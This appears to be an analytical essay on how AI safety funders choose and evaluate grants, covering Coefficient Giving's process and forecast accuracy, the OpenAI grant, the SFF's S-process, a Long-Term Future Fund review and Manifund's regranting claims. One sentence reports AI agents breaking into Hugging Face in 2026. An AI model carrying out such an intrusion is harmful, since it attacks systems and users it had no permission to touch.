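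3. The investigator writes a longer case for the grant. Approvers discuss it and make a decision, often within two weeks.
4. An outside partner, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, does the legal checks and pays the money.
5. The investigator asks for news of the project, commonly every six months, in a phone call or on a form.
6. As the grant nears its end, staff investigate again and decide whether to renew it.

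More than 99.5 percent of the grants that staff approve at the third step go on to receive money, so that step is effectively where the decision is made. Grantees do not have to write formal reports unless the law requires them. This saves researchers a great deal of paperwork, but it makes the organization's knowledge of a grant depend heavily on what the investigator asked and wrote down.

The process has become faster. In 2016 every grant needed the approval of both Tuna and Holden Karnofsky, who then led the organization. By 2026 a typical grant needed active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Staff approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first speaking with him. He wants to draw other top mathematicians into AI safety. Staff also approved their largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, for Resolution, a new alignment research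 organization led by Geoffrey Irving. A new organization has no record, so such a grant depends on the staff's opinion of its founder and plan.

Approving grants quickly makes sense if powerful AI may arrive within a few years, which the organization's leaders now think is possible. But relying on one approver instead of two also removes a check. If each approver would independently notice half of the bad proposals, two would catch 75 percent of them and one would catch 50 percent.

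Outsiders can see most of the grants but little of the reasoning behind them. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* says that staff publish almost all grants and omit some for reasons of safety, privacy or political sensitivity. The internal case for a grant, including doubts and forecasts, is in a separate document.

### Betting on a few large successes

The organization has long accepted that many of its grants will fail. In a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky called this approach hits-based giving. He compared two grants of $1 million. One would certainly prevent 500 deaths, while the other had a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing and a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000. Both would prevent 500 deaths on average, so he regarded them as equally good.

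He then argued that the best grants will often be risky. Governments have to justify their spending to voters and companies have to make a profit, so philanthropists are better placed to back ideas that look unpromising to most people. His examples included the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research behind the Green Revolution and Katharine McCormick's funding of early research on the contraceptive pill. He admitted that the list might reflect survivorship bias, since people remember the bets that paid off.

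This argument led Karnofsky to reject several ordinary rules of good grantmaking. He wrote that the organization would not require strong evidence, seek a high chance of success, defer to experts or expect to justify every grant fully in writing. He wanted as few people as possible to make each decision, because a committee tends to settle on something everybody can defend. He also thought the organization would lose too much by excluding advice from friends, although he wanted staff to disclose those ties and look for opposing views.

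A funder could use this reasoning to excuse any run of failures. Peter Hurford raised a version of this objection in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, suggesting that a funder who picks badly might in effect be giving at random. Hurford offered $1,500, later raised to $2,000, for a study of how often large foundations had succeeded with risky grants. The project ended in August 2017 because most foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and the rest had few from before 2000.

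The objection is partly answerable with arithmetic. If a tenth of grants are hits and each grant is independent, the chance of finding no hits among n grants is 0.9ⁿ. That is 12 percent for 20 grants and just under 5 percent for 29, so 29 failures with no hits would be good evidence that the funder had been too optimistic. If only one grant in a hundred is a hit, the funder would need about 300 failures, just as it takes about 300 quiet years to rule out a 1 percent annual risk. Coefficient Giving made more than 200 technical AI safety grants in 2025, so it could collect 300 results fairly quickly.

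But someone would have to recognize a hit. People could see that the new crops grew and that the pill prevented pregnancies, while a research result that prevents an AI catastrophe might look the same as one that prevents nothing. The grants are also not independent, so a large share of the portfolio could fail at once if today's alignment methods don't work on much more capable systems.

Karnofsky tried to separate hits-based giving from arrogance. He said that grantmakers should state their doubts, study the case against their ideas and behave honestly. These standards are sensible, and a reviewer could check whether staff meet them. But they only concern how staff make decisions, and staff could meet them all for years while choosing grants that did no good.

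### How accurate the forecasts were

The organization's best evidence about its own judgment comes from forecasts. When investigators recommend a grant, they can add predictions with a probability and a date, such as a 70 percent chance that the grantee will reach a milestone within a year. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto 2022) analyzes the results for all the organization's causes, not just AI.

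By March 2022 staff had made 2,850 predictions, and 1,345 of them had come due. Staff had marked 382 of these as true and 361 as false, so 743 could be scored. They had marked another 115 as "not assessed" and had not yet marked the remaining 487.

Prieto used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 70 percent prediction scores 0.09 if it comes true and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25. The staff's average was 0.217. Untrained volunteers in the first year of the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, scored about 0.21, though on different questions.

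The score has three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration

0.217 ≈ 0.250 − 0.037 + 0.004

**Uncertainty** depends only on how often the predicted events happened. Because 51 percent of them did, it is 0.51 × 0.49, or 0.25. A forecaster who knew only the overall rate, and predicted it for every event, would get this score.

**Resolution** measures how well forecasters separate likely events from unlikely ones. If staff could not do this, the events they called likely and those they called unlikely would both have happened 51 percent of the time, and resolution would be zero. A perfect forecaster would score 0.25. Staff scored 0.037, the same as if they had sorted events into two equal groups, one in which 70 percent happened and another in which 32 percent did.

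**Miscalibration** is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Prieto gives the other figures, and this one is calculated from them by subtraction. Its square root is about 0.06, so the probabilities were typically off by about six percentage points.

Staff were therefore good at knowing how uncertain they were, but much worse at predicting which events would happen. Perfect calibration would have improved their score only from 0.217 to 0.213. Prieto suggests that resolution was low because staff usually made each forecast in seconds or minutes. Better forecasts would take more research, and Prieto was unsure whether they would be worth the time.

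That doubt is fair for routine predictions, but a funder choosing among applicants needs resolution. If half of all projects succeed, a grantmaker who gives each a 50 percent chance is perfectly calibrated, but can't use those forecasts to decide which to fund.

Staff were worst calibrated on their most confident predictions. Events to which they gave more than a 90 percent chance happened only slightly more than half the time. There were eight such predictions, so probably five came true. Even with so few predictions, bad luck is an unlikely explanation. If such events really happened 95 percent of the time, there would be a less than 1 percent chance of five or fewer out of eight coming true.

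Prieto also found no clear relationship between accuracy and how far ahead staff predicted. About half of the predictions covered two years or less, and only 13 percent covered four years or more. Staff choose what to predict, and they may make long-range predictions only when the answer seems fairly predictable. The result is therefore little evidence of how accurate forecasts of AI risk over decades would be.

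If the 487 overdue, unscored predictions had an average score of 0.30, the combined average would rise to about 0.25, no better than predicting 50 percent every time. Prieto had no evidence that they were that bad. Many were waiting for a renewal decision, which is when staff normally score predictions. But they were not a random sample, and projects that staff have stopped following may well have gone worse than others.

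The person who made a prediction usually also scored it, because they knew the grantee best. Investigators could choose easy questions or interpret an unclear result in their own favor without meaning to. A colleague could rescore a random sample of 100 predictions to measure how much this matters.

The largest limitation is that none of the example predictions measures how much a grant reduced the risk of a catastrophe. Typical examples were whether a grantee would hire analysts within three months, have staff in two more European countries or find 100 groups to support. One investigator gave an 80 percent chance that "we will want to renew" the grant, which is a prediction about the organization's own future opinion. Another gave a 75 percent chance that a trusted expert would think the work very good. Such predictions can show whether investigators understand their grantees, but a project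 could meet all its milestones without reducing the risk at all.

The organization has grown and its AI spending has multiplied since 2022, so these figures may not describe its current staff. In February 2026 it began winding down its Forecasting Fund, according to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on using AI for forecasting. That fund supported outside projects, so closing it does not mean that staff have stopped making predictions about grants.

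### Surveys of what changed people's careers

Much of the organization's AI money has gone to what it calls capacity building, which means persuading talented people to work on AI risk and training them to do it. Bergal's team gave more than $150 million for this in 2025. The reasoning is that someone who persuades an equally able friend to enter the field roughly doubles their own contribution. This holds only if such efforts change people's careers, so in 2020 and 2023 the team surveyed people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to.

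The respondents included staff at AI companies and research groups as well as promising people early in their careers. In one part of the survey, the team asked them to name the four most important influences on their career path, without offering a list. Answers could be anything, including "my partner". These are some of the results from 2023:

| Influence | Respondents who named it, out of 329 | Share |
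|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Redwood Research | 9 | 3% |
| MATS, a research training program | 6 | 2% |

Sixty percent of respondents named at least one program or organization that the team was funding. This is decent evidence that people in the field remember these programs as important. Asking without a list was a good choice because people tend to tick whatever they are shown.

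Bergal acknowledges several weaknesses. The team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through the organizations it was evaluating. Respondents knew who was asking, and some presumably hoped for grants, which gave them a reason to think of programs the funder supported. The answers mostly reflected events from 2020 to 2022. Bergal says the team tries to correct for some of these problems when it uses the data.

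People who have settled into a career also tend to tell a tidy story about how they got there, and they remember a vivid weekend more easily than a year of gradually changing their minds. Adam Kaufman, a researcher at Redwood, told Bergal that talking to its chief executive in a hot tub at a student retreat was probably decisive in getting his job. He may be right, but he has no way to check whether he would have got the job without that conversation.

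The survey also leaves out nearly everyone the programs failed to influence, which can make the programs look more effective than they are. Suppose 1,000 students join university groups and 50 of them later work on AI safety, while 40 of 1,000 similar students who never join also go into the field. The groups have added 10 people. A survey of the 90 who entered the field could find that all 50 former members call their group a major influence, and a funder might then credit the groups with five times their real effect.

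Sometimes a program merely brings a person into the field sooner. Julian Hazell, then a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, said that a grant and a fellowship had given his career a quick start, but that he would probably have found his way into AI governance regardless. Catherine Brewer, another grantmaker there, guessed that knowing people in Oxford who worried about AI had sped her up by about six months. If a funder counted that as a whole 30-year career, it would overstate the benefit by a factor of 60. (The six months would matter more if the next few years turned out to be the decisive ones.)

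Several funders can also claim credit for the same person's work. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI testing organization Apollo Research, said "Apollo definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". He also credited a personal grant from another fund, advice from people in the San Francisco Bay Area and the philanthropists who provided his starting capital. If Apollo needed all of them, each could honestly claim full credit for the organization.

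A funder could not decide what to expand from the percentages alone, even if they were accurate. University groups reach far more people than a small research program does, so more respondents will name them. A funder would need to divide each program's real effect by its cost, and the survey provides neither figure.

### MATS and the count of people trained

Coefficient Giving's favorite example of a small, risky grant that succeeded is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a program in which trainees spend several months doing research with an experienced mentor. The funder's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), by Alexander Berger, traces MATS to a $250,000 grant in 2019 for a student side project. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, accepts between 4 and 7 percent of applicants, and reports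 that more than 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

Only six people named MATS in the 2023 career survey. MATS was still small in the years the survey covered, so the low count is not evidence of failure. But the funder could not have used the survey to predict early on that MATS would become one of its most prominent grantees, so someone had to make that judgment without survey data.

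The 80 percent figure is impressive, but it measures an output rather than the program's effect. A program that rejects about 19 out of 20 applicants selects people who are able, interested in AI safety and likely to find work in it. If 80 out of 100 alumni enter the field and 60 would have done so anyway, MATS has added 20 people; if 75 would have, it has added five. If a company would fill its ten safety jobs anyway, an alumnus who gets one may only displace another applicant, though the company may end up with a better researcher.

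Evaluators could check this by comparing narrowly accepted applicants with narrowly rejected ones. If 80 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second later worked in the field, evaluators would need about 62 people in each group to detect the difference, using the same standards of proof as the calculation that gave 1,800 years for halving a rare risk. A difference of ten percentage points would require about 229 in each group. MATS is large enough to supply the smaller sample within a few cohorts, and within a year or two evaluators could see what careers people had entered.

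People also disagree about whether more researchers make AI safer. In the online discussion of Bergal's article, one commenter argued that most current alignment work is useless, as most work in any field is, and that people who enter the field do more good by explaining the risks to others. The commenter also hoped that recruitment would not produce many new employees for AI companies. Berger, by contrast, mentions the number of alumni on big companies' safety teams as a sign of success, so the two could agree on every figure about MATS alumni and still disagree about whether the program helps.

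Bergal acknowledges that recruitment can also do harm, for example by giving influence to people who misuse it. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive convicted of fraud, was a major donor to the same community. Bergal's best guess is that the benefits have been much larger than the harms. The career survey could not test this, since its respondents were people working on the problem, describing what had led them to it.

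### The grant to OpenAI

The hardest of Open Philanthropy's AI grants to judge is still the $30 million over three years that it recommended in March 2017 for OpenAI, then a small nonprofit research laboratory. In return, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and shared responsibility for overseeing its work on safety and governance.

Open Philanthropy (2017) said that the case for the grant depended on a partnership with OpenAI, not on what OpenAI would do with the money. Staff thought OpenAI was fairly likely to be extraordinarily important if very powerful AI arrived early, perhaps within 20 years, and they wanted a close relationship with one of the few groups at the front of the field. They hoped to encourage alignment research at OpenAI and make safety work more respectable elsewhere. They also expected to learn how the field worked.

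The page also listed personal ties. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisors to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. In August 2017 the organization stopped publishing such relationships.

Staff planned informal yearly reviews and a deeper one after three years. They would ask whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did, whether OpenAI was still a leading laboratory and whether it had become a positive force for reducing risk. The staff's prediction about OpenAI's position in the field was right. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 and is one of the leading AI companies.

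In 2019, during the partnership, OpenAI created a for-profit company and raised $1 billion from Microsoft. The Amodeis left and helped found a competitor, Anthropic. Karnofsky gave up his board seat in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. In November 2023 Toner and three other directors fired OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and Toner lost her seat. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware approved a restructuring that left OpenAI's nonprofit with a 26 percent stake in the for-profit company. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that much of the foundation's value is that stake, not cash it can give away.

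Critics argue that the grant helped to speed up a dangerous technology. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, so the grant's $10 million a year equaled almost a third of its budget. Defenders reply that OpenAI's backers had pledged up to $1 billion, and that without the grant it would probably have raised money elsewhere or created its for-profit company sooner. If they are right, the grant had little effect on the speed of AI progress, but there is no way to test this.

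The grant may also have made OpenAI look safer than it was. Hoffman (2017) made this criticism within weeks of the announcement, arguing in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that OpenAI was mainly gaining an ally's approval. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. A young researcher worried about AI risk could reasonably have taken the grant as a sign that OpenAI was a good place to work.

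In the grant's favor, the board seat gave people concerned about safety a vote at a company that later became very important, and in 2023 the board used its power to remove Altman. If he had not returned, many of today's critics might consider the $30 million a bargain. Some defenders say the seat also led to good changes inside OpenAI that must remain confidential. That may be true, but outside assessors cannot give much weight to changes that nobody can describe to them.

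By its own reasoning, the organization made the grant for the partnership with OpenAI, and that partnership failed its clearest public test when the directors could not enforce their decision. This is evidence against the grant, but it doesn't prove that the grant did harm. The strongest evidence would be a detailed account of what Karnofsky proposed on the board, what OpenAI then did, and what it would probably have done otherwise.

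The case also shows that the simple argument for hits-based giving leaves out the harm a grant can do. In Karnofsky's example, a failed grant achieves nothing. But if a $1 million grant has a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 deaths and an equal chance of causing 5,000, its average benefit is zero. His essay did advise grantmakers to consider how much damage a misguided project could do. When a grant goes to a company that builds the technology in question, the size of that damage matters as much as the size of the benefit. USAID officials faced much the same problem with virus hunting, and they ended the program.

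Coefficient Giving's rules are stricter now. Investigators must keep a list of relatives, partners, close friends and financial interests that might affect their work, and the organization's lawyers can recommend an independent reviewer or take an investigator off a case. The *Conflict of Interest Policy* also discourages staff from joining grantees' boards, partly because directors owe the grantee loyalty and confidentiality. It suggests they attend board meetings as observers or give detailed feedback instead.

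Some personal and financial ties are hard to avoid in a small field. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025, according to the biography *Holden Karnofsky*. Berger disclosed in his letter that his wife had taken a job at MATS. Smith reports that Anthropic executives favor Coefficient Giving, which could become one of the main channels for donations when AI companies go public. Berger told Smith that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Still, staff may soon have to decide how much to give Anthropic's critics while receiving donations from its shareholders.

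### Outside experience and feedback

Critics also question whether the grantmakers have the right experience. The most detailed complaint came in 2025 from the head of an advocacy group that Open Philanthropy had declined to fund. The critic looked up the careers of staff at five AI safety funders and found nobody who had worked as a grantmaker at a traditional foundation. Nearly all, the critic found, had learned the job inside effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good.

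The complaint is partly about method. In the critic's earlier work on homelessness programs, judges gave each application points under published rules, such as up to eight for providing as many apartments as promised. Applicants could see why they had won or lost. When Open Philanthropy rejected the advocacy group, it said the group's counterfactual impact did not clear an "especially high bar" and gave no scores. Open Philanthropy has published criteria for AI governance grants, including an applicant's track record and cost-effectiveness, but staff weigh them together instead of adding up points.

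A disappointed applicant has a stake in the matter, and the comparison with homelessness is of limited help because officials in that field can count the people housed, while AI safety funders have no comparable outcome to count. A points system for AI policy grants would probably reward meetings with politicians or citations of papers, and applicants would soon arrange more of both. A career at an ordinary foundation would not have taught grantmakers which research prevents an AI catastrophe either.

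The critic is right that grantmakers cannot learn much from results they never see. Malaria funders can watch infection rates in the districts they support and drop the methods that fail. AI safety grantmakers mostly learn whether a project produced what it promised and whether colleagues admire it. Those colleagues often share their assumptions, so years of experience may make staff more confident without making them more accurate. People from other backgrounds could at least notice different problems. In 2026 Coefficient Giving hired Caleb Watney, a co-founder of a policy research institute, to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

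Coefficient Giving points to its record in response. Berger told Smith that progress in AI had made the early bets look "quite prescient". In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and OpenAI asked Redwood Research to help analyze the attack. Coefficient Giving had helped Redwood get started and has since recommended more than $70 million for it over two years. Berger said that Redwood and similar groups clearly would not exist without philanthropy.

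He is right that the organization saw early that AI would matter. It began funding the field in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, when few other donors were interested. This strengthens its claim to counterfactual impact, because in many cases nobody else was likely to fund the work. Redwood's role at Hugging Face is evidence that its researchers have skills a leading company needs in an emergency.

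None of this shows how far the grants have reduced the risk. In his list of achievements, Berger estimates an outcome for global health, more than 100,000 lives saved, and reports better conditions for more than 3 billion farm animals. For AI, he reports that the organization "jumpstarted the field" and supported people who went on to do important work, which are impressive outputs but not estimates of reduced risk.

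Staff could get better feedback without waiting for a catastrophe. Two grantmakers could score the same 50 proposals separately, and large disagreements would show how much a decision depends on who reads the application. Staff could also give a few outside researchers old write-ups with the results removed and ask them to predict which projects produced useful work. Both exercises would take time from people who are each responsible for tens of millions of dollars a year, so it makes sense to try them on a small sample first.

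## Smaller AI safety funders: part-time judges, later reviews and follow-on funding

Coefficient Giving's full-time staff choose its AI safety grants, but three smaller funders leave most of their grant decisions to people who also do other work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recruits a new panel for each round, the Long-Term Future Fund has a committee vote on grants, and Manifund gives individuals their own budgets to make grants, which it calls regranting.

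| | SFF | Long-Term Future Fund | Manifund regranting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants in 2025 | About $35 million | About $3 million | About $2 million |
| Main source of money | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | Individual donors | Individual donors |
| Who decides | Panel members separately, then Tallinn | A committee, by vote | One regrantor at a time |
| What it publishes | Amounts, and which group of judges recommended them | Reasons for some grants | Every grant, often with the regrantor's reasons |

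### How the SFF combines its judges' opinions

The SFF calls its judges recommenders. Twelve of them recommended $34.33 million in grants in 2025, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The S in "S-process" stands for simulation, and the method works roughly like this:

1. An applicant normally needs a small "speculation grant" to enter the round. Trusted individuals called speculators approve these, usually within weeks.
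2. Each recommender enters three settings for an applicant: how valuable the first dollar would be, how much money the applicant could receive before another dollar was worth nothing, and how quickly the value falls in between.
3. The recommenders discuss their disagreements and revise their settings.
4. Tallinn enters similar settings for the recommenders, which determine how much money each of them directs.
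5. An algorithm goes around the recommenders in turn. At each turn it gives a small sum, such as $1,000, to the applicant for whom that recommender thinks the next dollar would do the most good.
6. Tallinn looks at the resulting list of grants and makes final adjustments.

If the value falls in a straight line, the next dollar is worth:

value = v × (1 − x / m)

Here v is the value of the first dollar, x is what the applicant has already received from all the recommenders, and m is the amount at which more money becomes useless.

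Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, have $60,000 each and give it away $20,000 at a time. They agree on how much each applicant could use but not on how good the applicants are:

| Applicant | Ana's value for the first dollar | Ben's value for the first dollar | More money is useless after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10 | 7 | $100,000 |
| Summer school | 7 | 4 | $60,000 |
| Film | 0 | 9 | $60,000 |

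The algorithm then takes six turns:

| Turn | Recommender | Best choice for the next dollar | Second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Laboratory (10) | School (7) |
| 2 | Ben | Film (9) | Laboratory (5.6) |
| 3 | Ana | Laboratory (8) | School (7) |
| 4 | Ben | Film (6) | Laboratory (4.2) |
| 5 | Ana | School (7) | Laboratory (6) |
| 6 | Ben | Laboratory (4.2) | Film (3) |

The laboratory gets $60,000, the film $40,000 and the school $20,000. Ana thinks the film is worthless, yet it receives twice as much as the school, which both of them like. If they had pooled their money and averaged their values, the school would have received $40,000 and the film $20,000.

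The S-process therefore favors projects that one judge loves over projects that everyone finds acceptable. In 2025 the SFF recommended $1.607 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, and 97 percent of that came from one group of three recommenders. This suits hits-based giving, but it is more dangerous when a project could do harm. At least in the early rounds, the algorithm did not distinguish between projects a recommender thought harmful and projects they thought useless, so a recommender who expected harm could only try to persuade the others not to fund the project.

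The settings also reward applicants who ask for a lot. If an organization says it could use $200,000, the dollar after the first $100,000 counts half as much in the formula as the first dollar. If it finds plausible uses for $400,000, that same dollar counts three-quarters as much, so the organization is more likely to get the $200,000 it originally wanted.

Recommenders can try to game the process too. In *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Oliver Habryka, who helped build the process, told Chen that a recommender might rank an organization low because they expect someone else to fund it. In the example, this would backfire on Ana. If she entered zero for the laboratory, Ben would give it only $20,000 and all her money would go to the school. But a recommender who guessed correctly could save money for other favorites. Habryka wants the funder to decide last, partly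 so that someone can look for this.

The SFF has a clear way to combine opinions, but the settings are not predictions that anyone can check. A recommender who doubled every value would make the same grants. The panel could also record a few forecasts, such as whether an applicant will publish a promised tool within two years, and Tallinn could use the results when deciding whom to trust in later rounds.

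### A committee that votes and explains itself

The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017 and mostly gives individuals and new projects grants of $5,000 to $200,000. Its managers score each application from −5 to +5, and the fund generally supports those whose average score passes a threshold. With a threshold of 2.5, an application scored 5, 4, 0 and −1 would fail because its average is 2, while one that every manager scored 3 would pass. Under the S-process, the manager who gave the first application a 5 might have funded it without the other managers' support.

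At first the fund gave mostly to established organizations and said little about why. From November 2018 a new committee made more speculative grants and published longer explanations, some of which drew scathing comments from readers. These explanations let a reviewer compare what a grantee did with what the committee had hoped for. The fund has since published reports much less regularly.

### The 2021 review

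In 2021 Nuño Sempere looked at how 23 of these grants had turned out in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*. The fund had made them in November 2018 and April 2019, so the grantees had at least two years to produce something. Sempere left out five other grants, totaling $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

Sempere deliberately used a quick method. He searched for each grantee on Google and two online forums, contacted very few people, and judged whether the project had achieved its stated purpose or something similarly valuable.

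| Sempere's judgment | Grants | Money | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | 18% |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | 14% |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | 36% |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 | 100% |

Eleven grants did as well as expected or better, and six did worse. Between 48 and 74 percent of all the grants met expectations, depending on how the other six turned out. Measured by money, the range is wider, from 41 to 76 percent. At first, Sempere took a lack of online results as a sign of failure, but after following up on some of the grants, Sempere found that several people had done work that was unpublished or hard to find.

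Sempere rated two grants as successful that had produced the outputs they promised, but the ratings are weak evidence about whether either grant reduced the risk from AI. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated this grant more successful than expected, at a cost of roughly 7 cents a view, but added that its value depended on whether the videos led anyone to become a researcher or donor, or changed society more broadly. A community center in Moscow received $50,000 and, according to its organizer, survived until 2020 because of the grant and then supported itself. Sempere rated this grant as successful as expected, although the case that it did any good was about as strong as it had been three years earlier.

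Sempere found the fund's success rate a little disappointing but thought it might be right for a funder that takes risks. A commenter thought so many successes meant the fund was being too cautious. The table can't be used to settle this disagreement because it leaves out how much each success was worth. A grant that produced 99 percent of the total benefit would count the same as a successful weekend workshop. Sempere agreed that this was one of the review's weaknesses.

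The full version, which explains the judgment on every grant, is private. Sempere showed it to some of the fund's managers, and a few found it useful. But he worried that publishing it would hurt people who had taken sensible risks and failed. A mistaken rating could also damage the career of someone with little public reputation to offset it. These are good reasons to protect individuals, but without the full version donors can't check 21 of the 23 ratings. The fund could ask applicants whether they would accept a published review, and at least one grantee from 2019 offered to let Sempere publish the assessment of their work. A second reviewer could also rate the same grants independently.

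The review's most useful finding for a grantmaker is that people who had already done similar work seemed to do much better than those who had not. A fund could use this to choose less risky grants, but it would then turn away newcomers who cannot afford to work unpaid first.

Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had already done such a review. The head of the organization that ran the fund welcomed the review and suggested paying $2,000 for any future evaluation that forum users rated highly enough. A manager of the fund later agreed that it should publish more reviews of past grants. The manager wrote that the fund had commissioned some but was unhappy with the results and was looking for a better approach. The manager did not explain what was wrong with them, so other funders could not learn from the attempt.

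Giving What We Can, a charity that advises donors, tried to evaluate funders instead of grants. In *Evaluation report*, Townsend (2023) compared the Long-Term Future Fund with a similar fund run by Longview Philanthropy. The team spent about ten working days on each organization and found no clear reason to prefer either, so it planned to split its money equally between them. Townsend warned that experts in this field often disagree about whether a grant is good, and that there is no agreed way to measure success. The equal split mostly reflects how little the team could find out. Townsend also acknowledged that Giving What We Can had helped create the Longview fund.

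### Regranting and the 53-fold return

Manifund's regrantors are mostly AI safety researchers and other specialists with budgets of $50,000 to $400,000. A regrantor picks a project, and Manifund checks that the grant is legal and fits its mission, then sends the money, sometimes within days. The public can see who approved each grant. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants to 201 projects, worth $5.1 million, or about $15,000 per grant.

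Regranting makes use of what individual regrantors know about applicants. In August 2023, Evan Hubinger and three other regrantors gave a total of $143,000 to the researchers who soon founded Timaeus, which studies how structure develops inside neural networks during training. Hubinger had mentored Jesse Hoogland, one of the founders, so he knew more about Hoogland's ability than a stranger could have learned from an application, but he also had a personal reason to think well of him.

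Timaeus later raised much more money. In June 2026 it announced that it was merging into Resolution, the alignment organization that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats the first grant as if it had been an investment in a startup:

1. Timaeus raised $599,700 from all its funders in 2023.
2. About half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, but to be cautious, Manifund credits Timaeus with 20 percent of the $160 million, or $32 million.
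3. Dividing $32 million by $599,700 gives a return of about 53 times.
4. Multiplying the $143,000 by 53 gives $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had budgeted for all its regranting.

The calculation assumes that Timaeus sold the same share of itself to funders each year. But when a real startup sells new shares, the earlier investors own a smaller part of it. If Timaeus sold 20 percent of itself each year, the 2023 funders would keep only 0.8³, or 51 percent, of their original share after three more years. Other reasonable changes also make a large difference:

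| Version of the calculation | Value of the $143,000 grant |
|---|---|
| Manifund's version | $7.6 million |
| Timaeus gets credit for 50 percent of the Resolution grant | $19 million |
| Timaeus gets credit for 10 percent | $3.8 million |
| Timaeus sells 20 percent of itself in new shares each year | $3.9 million |
| Divide by the growth in Coefficient Giving's AI spending since 2024 | $1.3 million |

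The last row accounts for the growth in funding across the whole field. Coefficient Giving expected to commit about six times as much to AI safety in 2026 as in 2024, so an organization that kept the same share of that money would have grown sixfold.

The main problem is that Manifund's formula counts the $160 million as a return when it is a cost, and better assumptions would not fix that. A startup's price reflects the profits investors expect, and they lose money if those profits never come. Resolution's grant pays for research it has yet to do. If that research turns out to be useless, the field will have wasted $160 million, but the formula will still give a return of 53 times.

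Counterfactual impact was probably much smaller as well. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Richardson (2025) thought Timaeus would probably have won its later funding anyway, and credited Manifund with helping it start several months sooner. The formula counts the whole organization rather than just the earlier start.

### What follow-on funding can show

Follow-on funding is some evidence of quality, since a second funder has looked at the project and agreed to pay for it. How much evidence it adds depends on whether the second funder judged independently. Suppose half of all projects are good, and each funder approves 70 percent of the good ones and 30 percent of the bad ones. After one approval, the chance that a project is good is 70 percent. A second, independent approval raises it to 84 percent (0.49 / 0.58). But if the second funder just follows the first, the chance stays at 70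 percent, however much money it gives.

Timaeus's later funders were not fully independent of the first. Hoogland told Richardson that the public grant from Manifund had played a significant role in getting money from the SFF and others, because they could see who was backing the work and why. This is good evidence that the first grant helped Timaeus, but it makes the later grants weaker evidence that the research is good. AI safety funders also read the same papers, ask many of the same experts and share many beliefs about which research matters, so if those beliefs are wrong, they could all make the same mistake.

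Manifund (2026) goes further and argues that "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program". This makes some sense, since one big enough success can justify a whole program if the other grants do no serious harm. But Manifund would first have to show how much good the Timaeus grant did, and a 53-fold increase in funding does not measure that.

A list of successes is also weak evidence that regrantors choose well. Manifund asked an AI model to rank its past grants and presented six of the best. If 3 percent of new projects in this field do that well, a donor who picked 201 of them at random would expect about six such successes. A fairer test would take all the projects that sought money on Manifund's site in 2023 and compare those that regrantors funded with similar ones they passed over. The site is public, so an outsider could begin this test without permission.

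Some of the six have better evidence of success than further funding. Regrantors gave $2,500 to Neuronpedia, which later built tools for looking inside AI models. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use those tools. Another $190,000 paid for a set of 3,600 test questions about dangerous knowledge, which has become a standard test for methods of making AI models forget it. This use is better evidence because researchers had their own reasons to adopt these products, whatever they thought of the funders.

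### Forecasting who will use the work

FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, tried to predict this kind of use before donors gave any money. Its *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* covers 18 AI safety proposals that were looking for funding at the end of July 2026. For each, the company asked whether, by the end of 2028, a named outsider would do something costly, on the public record, that relied on the project's new work. Passing citations and social media posts do not count.

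The system made three forecasts per proposal, one for a donor who gives nothing, one for a donor who gives part of the money and one for a donor who fills the whole gap. The forecast for giving nothing allows for other funders stepping in, so the difference between the first and last is an estimate of the donor's counterfactual impact on use. All 54 forecasts cost $57. These are six of the 18 proposals:

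| Proposal and what would count as success | Amount sought | Chance if the donor gives nothing | Chance if the donor gives it all | Cost per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
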